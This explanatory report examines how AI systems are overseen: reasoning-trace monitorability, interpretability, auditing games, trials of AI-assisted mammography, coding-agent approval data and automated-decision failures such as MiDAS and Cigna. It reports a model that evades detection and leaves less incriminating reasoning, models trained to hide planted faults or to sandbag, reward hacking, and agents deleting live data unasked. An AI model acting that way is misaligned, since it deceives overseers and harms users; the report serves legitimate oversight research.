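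In a second test by Li and colleagues, an AI monitor picked out the answers that an appeal to authority had changed. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did as well, so the test gives no evidence that the trace helped. The lender should make the same comparison before paying for a system that reads traces, since checking only the decision and the file might catch as much.

### Traces of recent models

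Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour. It has recently declined in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its traces. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques beyond reading traces.

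In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be, but if the flags depended on the traces, a lower detection rate could explain part of the fall. A monitor that caught 80% of Sol's lapses and 40% of Astra's would flag Astra half as often even if the two models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

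Other developers report similar difficulties. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its traces remained legible. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, but its own tests found less unfaithful reasoning in more powerful models, so not every measure is getting worse.

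Davies and Bearman want developers to report on five things: outside access to traces and details of the model's design, the readability of the traces, their faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and "uplift". Uplift is how much better a monitor performs when it can read the traces as well as see the model's actions. It is the most useful of these measures for deciding whether a partial explanation is worth having, because it compares oversight with and without the explanation. Each item has appeared in at least one developer's reports, but none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports on all five. Their tests also differ too much for a fair comparison between them.

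Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training for monitorability improved it, whether or not it had deteriorated beforehand. It is still unclear how well the improvement survives further training. Korbak and colleagues also warn that rewarding a model for traces that look acceptable may make them less faithful. For example, a lender that trained its system to write traces its compliance staff approved of could get tidier traces that reveal less about its decisions.

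### Partial accounts of a model's internals

Looking inside the model avoids relying on text that the model wrote. One way to do this is with an attribution graph, a diagram of how some of the activity inside a model led to one output. Researchers at Anthropic used them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method has five steps:

1. Train a substitute for parts of the model, made of "features" that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or missed payments.
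2. Run a single prompt and record which features become active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Remove the weak links and group similar features, so that the diagram is small enough to read.
5. Change a feature inside the original model and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This result is evidence for the graph beyond its plausibility, because the replacement tested a prediction on the original model.

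Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a graph shows only part of what the model did, and the substitute model may work differently from the original. A graph can also take hours of expert work to interpret, so the lender could not use one for each of its million monthly decisions. It could use a few in an audit, for example to check whether a feature related to postcodes contributes to refusals.

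Some behaviour may not have a compact explanation. Li and colleagues ran seven analyses of how an appeal to authority changed a model's answers, and none isolated a small part of the model responsible for the change. They note that such a part may exist and their methods may have missed it.

Researchers disagree about how much to expect from interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Korbak and colleagues thought it would need further breakthroughs to yield dependable oversight tools. Until then, a cautious overseer would treat a partial account of a model's internals as one piece of evidence and check it against the model's behaviour. Audits of models with planted faults give some idea of how much such accounts add.

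### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was scored.

Once people know a model's hidden behaviour, they can't repeat the audit, which makes it hard to compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a reusable test with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models.

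The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversations generated by another auditing program | 30.9% |
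| Choosing the opening words of the model's replies, with many variations | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many variations | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many variations | 58.0% |

The last three tools used a second AI model to produce a wide range of prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor rarely used them well. In two-thirds of the runs where the auditor could make the audited model continue plain text, it never did so.

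Tools that inspect the model's internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the auditor slightly worse. They did help in some cases. With one tool, which separates a model's activity into recognisable features, the auditor found a bias against AI regulation in 8 runs out of 16, up from 1. But with two of the tools that only varied the prompts, it found the bias in 15.

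The auditor sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it. One model tended to cheat on programming tests, and features related to the format of programming problems were active. The auditor still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Encouraging honesty backfired because models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false confessions. Participants in the earlier experiments also had trouble using correct evidence they were shown, so better evidence may not improve an audit if the auditor doesn't know how to use it.

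The scoring was also generous. Every model had a planted fault, and wrong guesses were not penalized as long as one of the ten was right. A real auditor who gave the lender ten possible faults, nine of which did not exist, would create a lot of work. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) counted false accusations as errors. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations prepared five models, two that performed below their real ability in tests and three that were harmless but had odd habits. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to classify them. They classified one correctly and accused all three harmless models. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Tossing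 a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

The game included only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't establish how often such audits fail. The opposing team had also designed the models to be misleading, and in an easier practice game the auditors missed only one faulty model. Even so, an audit report that clears a model or finds it faulty should come with evidence of how often the same auditors are right. The lender could gather such evidence, since 240 person-hours is only about 0.3% of the time needed to review a month's decisions.

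### How much access auditors get

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need more than black-box access. White-box access also lets them modify the model, and documents about its development and training data can show them where to look.

AuditBench's best tools didn't touch the model's internals, but they used controls that ordinary chat services don't normally offer, such as making the model write the user's side of a conversation. An auditor who could only use the lender's public website would have even less to work with than the one that succeeded 35.5% of the time. In the game by Taylor and colleagues, examining the internals was more promising than studying the outputs, and further training was the most effective technique. The auditors should therefore have several kinds of access, since nobody knows beforehand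 which will reveal the fault.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outside evaluators use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning traces. The published report omits some details, but METR states that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

That kind of statement makes a partial account more trustworthy, because a reader who can't see the missing part has an independent party's word that it wouldn't change the conclusion. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor could likewise compare a sample of the lender's refusal letters with the full model and report whether the letters left out anything important.

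The arrangement depends on whether evaluators can publish unfavorable findings. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the raw traces, but it had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, but readers couldn't know whether the approval requirement had affected the wording.

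The newest arrangements give evaluators more freedom. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

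These embedded evaluators can follow a model as it changes, which addresses the problem of audits going out of date. They can also see how a company uses a model internally before its public release. But they depend on agreements with the companies they examine, whereas bank examiners have legal powers. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help confirm its safety claims and protect against blind spots. Its support for these assessments will be tested when one contradicts a claim it has already made.

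Some information may still remain unavailable. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying that it would generally seek to share details of a model's architecture when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that such details carry a high risk of accidental leaks. Architecture matters because a model that can do more reasoning without text leaves less of it in its trace. Davies and Bearman recommend that embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation repeat their comparison of the three developers with deeper access.

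### From planted faults to natural ones

Researchers can measure success on planted faults because they know what the fault is, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A fault that develops gradually over months of general training could be spread much more widely through the model. In the same study, average success across tools ranged from 22% to 51% depending only on how the researchers had trained the models, so results on one kind of planted fault don't generalize well even to another kind.

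Natural faults could also be easier to find in some cases. Taylor and colleagues point out that their opponents trained the hidden behaviour into the models directly, as a malicious developer might. If a model developed the same behaviour by accident, its reasoning traces might reveal it.

Planted hints have a similar limitation. A sentence about a Stanford professor stands out, so a trace can easily mention it, but the influences that worry a lender, such as a slight penalty for certain jobs, are part of the ordinary data. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for unfaithful traces on standard questions with nothing added. One sign of an unfaithful trace is that the model answers "yes" to two contradictory questions and gives a different argument each time. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely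 faithful. The lender could try this test by asking its system whether applicant A is a better risk than applicant B, and then whether B is a better risk than A.

When auditors of a real system find nothing, they also can't tell whether the model is sound or they missed a fault. To reduce this uncertainty, the lender can train faults into copies of its own model, such as a penalty for listed postcodes, and give auditors these copies alongside clean ones. If the auditors found 12 of 20 planted faults and accused 3 of 20 clean copies, the lender would have a rough detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 15% for faults of that kind. It should plant the faults in several ways, because auditors who find one sort may miss another. These tests would not show whether auditors could find a fault in the data, such as the nurse's merged credit file.

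## Field trials and records of AI systems in use

Researchers who plant faults know the right answers in advance, but in everyday use the right answer sometimes becomes known only later. For example, when radiologists miss a breast cancer, a doctor often diagnoses it within a couple of years. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women used such diagnoses to test whether AI could safely reduce the number of times radiologists read each scan.

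### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports a trial in which half of the women, chosen at random, got this double reading without AI. For the other half, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans expected at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

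The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious spots on the image, but the radiologists read the scan without the marks before turning them on. The system flagged the riskiest 1% of scans separately, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The score and marks are a partial explanation because they show the radiologist where to look, but not why a spot looks like cancer. Hiding the marks at first resembles the cognitive forcing described earlier. By contrast, Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, even though overseers usually worry that people will anchor on a score. They expected low scores to prevent false alarms and high scores to prevent missed cancers.

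The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

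| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer rates imply about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, so screening with AI found 338 of about 420 cancers, and standard screening found 262 of about 355. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings and had almost the same number of false alarms. The trial did not measure reading time, but Lång and colleagues estimated that AI would save 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women, at 50 scans an hour.

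The result for interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction, but the 95% interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore doesn't establish a reduction, though it does meet the researchers' preset standard of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

Screening with AI also found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Unless chance explains the gap, most of the additional cancers would otherwise have surfaced later or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, with no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer. This is reassuring, but further rounds of screening are needed to show how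 many women benefited.

### How the radiologists used the score

Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 80,000 women by risk score.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 scans an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours per cancer found in the lowest-risk group. In the highest-risk group, they spent about half an hour per cancer, even with two people reading each scan. This strongly supports directing human attention by risk.

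Someone read every scan in the trial, so it did not test whether the lowest group could go unread. A hospital that stopped reading most of these scans should still read a random sample of them, as the lender should with its confident decisions.

The radiologists did not always act on the system's flags. They recalled 189 of the 490 women whose scans it flagged as the riskiest, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. If they had recalled all 490 and none of the other 301 had cancer, false alarms would have risen by about half, from 617 to 918. Some of those 301 women may have had a cancer that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but the breakdown doesn't include later diagnoses.

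These reviewers did much better than most participants in the experiments described earlier. They had advantages that a loan clerk may lack: most read thousands of scans a year, the evidence was in the image in front of them, and further tests soon showed whether a recall was justified. The trial can't establish which of these mattered most.

Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias because false alarms had not increased, but false alarms reveal only excessive trust in high scores. Excessive trust in low scores would lead to missed cancers, and checking for that required the later result on interval cancers. Recruitment also lasted only 20 months, and Lång and colleagues warned that good results could encourage over-reliance in future.

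### Why later diagnoses are such a good check

In cancer screening, hospitals can discover both false alarms and missed cancers without judging whether the AI's reasons were convincing. If a radiologist recalls a healthy woman, further tests usually reveal the mistake. If a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, a later diagnosis, recorded in the Swedish cancer registry, may reveal the error.

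Later diagnoses can also help test new versions of the software. The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* ran two versions on old scans from women whose later diagnoses were known. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. A test like this can show whether an update has improved the score, but not how radiologists will respond to it.

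The lender can discover only mistaken approvals in this way, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Similarly, an employer never learns how the job applicants it rejected would have performed.

Even where outcomes are available, they can take years to measure. The Swedish trial began in April 2021, and Gommers and colleagues published the result for interval cancers in January 2026. A company that updates its model every month could not wait that long for results on each version.

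The Swedish trial also tested the scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers together, so it can't show how much the marks contributed. Other screening trials used AI differently and got different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by about 4%, and a Korean study in which AI assisted a single reader and detection was 13.8% higher. The review averages these two results with the Swedish trial's but advises against using the average, because the studies were designed to answer different questions. The Swedish result therefore supports one way of combining people and AI, but doesn't show that adding a score to any human review will help.

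### Approving steps and rejecting plans

Usage records of coding agents cover far more people than the trial, but they rarely include an outcome as clear as a cancer diagnosis. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of its plans, which it presents before starting work.

Neither figure measures how often people catch problems. If 97% of the requested actions were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. People may also reject a sound plan because they thought of something they prefer. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with plans. A plan describes the whole task, so users can compare it with what they wanted more easily than they can a single command.

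Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new users with experienced ones. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

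One interpretation is that people stop paying attention. Anthropic's August data give this some support, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder also played down the rise in interruptions, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. If turns are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in a four-turn session rises from 19% to 31%. The difference is real, but more than two-thirds of such sessions would still have no interruptions.

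Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. In its sample of interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) fits this interpretation. Across about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Experts delegated more steps, with each instruction setting off about 12 actions compared with five for a novice, yet their sessions succeeded more often. However, an AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it counted the user correcting the agent, rather than the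 reverse, as a sign of expertise. A session that went badly could therefore have made its user look like a novice.

The rise in interruptions also has less favorable explanations. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up after ten.

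Both interpretations could be true, and the records can't show how much each explains, because they include approvals and interruptions but not the errors people missed. The best argument for giving up step-by-step approval is that people block few dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, they blocked only 13.6%, so a user who stops approving commands one by one may not lose much protection.

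But approving plans and interrupting agents still leaves gaps in supervision. A person approves a plan before the agent has made any mistakes in carrying it out, and can interrupt only while watching. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 40 minutes, and few people would watch closely for that long. Some actions also can't be undone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents on its public platform, about 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible.

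Software is also unusually easy to supervise, as Anthropic notes, because people can test it before releasing it. If the lender's managers approved its agent's plan and stopped the agent whenever refusals jumped, they could catch a bad policy or a sudden fault. They would still miss the nurse's merged file, because the plan would be sound and one extra refusal would not stand out.

### Harm in flagged sessions

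Anthropic also compared the harm under manual approval and under auto mode, its automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose holders had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

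The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that auto mode prevented harm, because users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval for the most dangerous work. A developer working on a live database has more opportunity to cause harm than one building a hobby project, whichever mode they use.

Looking only at flagged sessions creates another problem. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer, even though the two modes were equally harmful, because the systems had flagged more of its harmless sessions. The opposite bias could hide part of a real benefit.

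Anthropic could settle the question by assigning the mode at random and counting serious harm across all sessions. The current data support the narrower conclusion that having a person approve an agent's actions doesn't guarantee safety, because serious harm still occurred in some real sessions with manual approval.

### When output doubles and review doesn't

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to review when AI greatly increases the amount of work. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go in. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early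 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

The number of contributors also grew, so total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts these shares into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

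| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. Nearly all the extra changes were either approved without comment or not reviewed by any other person. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong, but a company that checked only whether someone had approved each change could not distinguish this from a careless approval.

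The reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance. Human review became less common because of the volume of work and because the company began to route some changes through automated approval.

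Public software projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", roughly people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low in early 2024, before they had such tools, so agents can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

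He and colleagues found that, despite the thinner review, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly across the company. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because if the new code had often broken the product, someone would probably have had to undo it.

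Reversals are a weak measure of less obvious faults, however. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and fewer people were now reading the code. Developers may also repair a bad change instead of reversing it. A security hole may stay hidden until an attacker finds it, and code that works today may be hard to modify next year. The study ended in April 2026, soon after much of the growth, which left little time for such problems to appear.

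The number of failures can also increase when the failure rate does not. He et al. estimate that as developers used AI more, reversals per developer rose by 40% while total changes per developer rose by 80%. A smaller share of changes was reversed, but a customer who depends on the software may care more about the number of failures than the rate.

The lender would have the same problem if it judged its refusals by how many it later overturned. If reviewers stopped looking for merged files and few applicants appealed, the number of overturned refusals could stay flat while wrong refusals doubled. The nurse's case would be counted only if she complained and someone then found the mistake.

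Reviewing code also spreads knowledge of it among colleagues. If an unreviewed change fails, the company may have nobody who understands it, even if it knows who submitted it. A stable rate of reversals is not evidence that colleagues are still learning the code.

### Combining real work with random assignment

The Swedish trial shows that trained people can find most of the cases that matter even when such cases are rare. Fewer than 1% of the women in the trial had a cancer diagnosed at screening or in the following two years, whereas AI errors were far more common in most of the experiments described earlier. The software company's experience shows that an organisation under pressure may change its procedure, which a short experiment with a fixed procedure can't show.

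The usage records and the company study can't cleanly separate the causes of what they describe. Developers at the company chose when to start using AI, and early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. New models, automated reviewers and pressure to meet the target arrived during the same months. The direction of cause can also be unclear. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggests that a rising volume of changes may lead developers to adopt AI review, so a link between the two wouldn't show that AI review causes the overload.

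The Swedish trial avoided much of this by assigning women at random within an ordinary screening programme. Only 172 of 106,106 women opted out. The lender could also randomly assign applications to automated review, one human reviewer or two, and record how long each review took and which decisions changed. It could then compare defaults among the approved applications. It would need to investigate a random sample of refusals from each group in depth, including the source records, because waiting for defaults would never reveal that the nurse's debts belonged to someone else.

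## Case reports of review and audit in practice

Trials measure how well a procedure works on average, but case reports are better at showing how people missed a particular fault they could have noticed. The four cases here concern a state benefits agency, a health insurer, a city's hiring law and an AI developer.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In many of them, the system made the finding by itself and set the penalty. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a state lawyer later told a court the agency had also run MiDAS on claims going back another six years.

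MiDAS often lacked the facts it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major fault in importing data. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that in 2014 the agency failed to properly notify the people MiDAS accused, so they couldn't appeal in time.

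There were at least two warning signs. The state auditor found in February 2016 that fraud findings had been upheld in only 8% of appeals. This figure could have been misleading, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The second sign was that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan. Better detection of real fraud could also explain this growth, so someone needed to check the cases.

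Michigan reviewed unemployment fraud cases after a member of Congress, Sander Levin, asked for an inquiry. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93%. By then the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had stopped issuing automatic findings. It later agreed to make that change binding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

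The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more cases, from the same period, in which staff had played some part. The Associated Press (2017) reported that, with roughly half of these done, the agency had reversed about 44%. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year.

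The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but this may be because they handled cases with better evidence. Nearly half of the findings they took part in were still wrong. In August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

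A very small sample could have exposed the fault. MiDAS flagged about 2,400 cases a month on average. If the agency had picked 30 of the automatic findings at random after the first month and investigated each for two hours, it would have found about 28 to be wrong. That result would have put the true error rate between 78% and 99%. After 60 hours of work, the agency could have stopped the system with about 51,000 cases still to come. Even reviewers who recognised only one wrong finding in seven would have had a 98% chance of spotting at least one in the sample.

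As with the nurse's merged credit file, however, the reviewers would have had to look beyond the data in the system and check with the claimant or the employer. A notice listing the earnings records behind each accusation would also have helped, because the accused could have pointed out what was missing.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer denies it for medical reasons. The insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to pick out claims for denial, and its doctors then signed the denials. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. By comparison, the lender's clerk who signs ninety refusals an hour spends 40 seconds on each.

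Another figure supports this average, which could be misleading on its own. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), internal documents show that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a single month. If she had spent 160 hours that month on these claims alone, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

ProPublica found that the process let the doctors deny claims without opening the patients' records, although they could have opened them. Patients saw even less, as PBS reported that most explanations health insurers give for denials are vague.

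Cigna called the reporting "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. Healthcare Dive reports that Cigna also defended PxDx as a standard review similar to those of other insurers. There is a reasonable argument for reviewing claims in batches. If a payment rule is right and nothing in a patient's file could change the result, opening the file wastes a doctor's time, and the doctor should check the rule instead. But to rely on this argument, Cigna would need evidence that nothing in the files could change the result.

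In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in California, alleging that it wrongfully handed PxDx its duty to evaluate claims and misled customers into believing that their health plan would assess each claim individually. Because the case is about whether anyone reviewed the claims, the patients may not need to show that PxDx applied its rules incorrectly. In the similar Dutch case against Uber, the lack of a human reviewer was enough.

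Neither the reporting nor the lawsuit establishes how many denials were wrong. Axios reports that Cigna's customers won about 80% of their appeals, but PBS cites federal data showing that customers appealed only about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021. If Cigna's customers appealed at the same rate, successful appeals would account for 0.16% of its denials and failed ones for 0.04%. The error rate could then be anywhere from 0.16% to 99.96%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. In Michigan, the appeals gave nearly the same error rate as the later review, but nobody could have known that before that review.

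Journalists with access to internal documents exposed the speed of the denials. A regulator could have found it sooner by asking for the times when doctors opened and signed each case. This check takes little work and doesn't require understanding the software, but a company that expected it could make its doctors wait before signing.

To find out whether the denials were right, Cigna needed to review a random sample of them. In the 100 hours its doctors spent signing denials, they could have examined 400 full patient files for 15 minutes each. Assuming they judged the files correctly, this would have measured the error rate to within about five percentage points. Reviewing a sample would not have satisfied a law that requires a doctor to review every claim, but Cigna would have learned far more about its denials from it than from the signatures.

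Reviewing every claim properly would have taken much longer. A ProPublica follow-up, republished by PNHP, describes time targets for other kinds of review at Cigna, including four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. At that pace, 300,000 denials would take 20,000 hours. Some medical directors complained to Day that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. Day and others described the figure as a maximum, while Cigna said it was the average time its doctors took.

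### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools in hiring and promotion. It requires an independent bias audit every year, which the employer must publish, and notice to candidates that the employer uses such a tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. Under the city's rules, the audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Its main measure is the impact ratio:

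impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 30% of men and 27% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.9. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool would look fine. But suppose the employer used it for two kinds of job.

| | Men who passed | Women who passed | Lower impact ratio |
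|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 100 of 500 | 170 of 500 | 0.59, for men |
| Management jobs | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.50, for women |
| Both together | 300 of 1,000 | 270 of 1,000 | 0.90, for women |

The tool strongly favours women for warehouse jobs and men for management jobs, but these differences nearly cancel out in the combined figure. An auditor who reported each job separately would find the problem immediately.

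Other faults would remain hidden even then. If the tool picked the most capable men and chose women at random, both groups could have the same selection rate, even though the tool would reject many capable women. The required ratios also don't cover age or disability. A candidate whom the tool rejected because it misread her CV would learn nothing useful from the ratio for women.

Candidates and the city often had even less information. A newsletter from the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law or may not use such a tool. Candidates who don't know that software screened them are also unlikely to complain.

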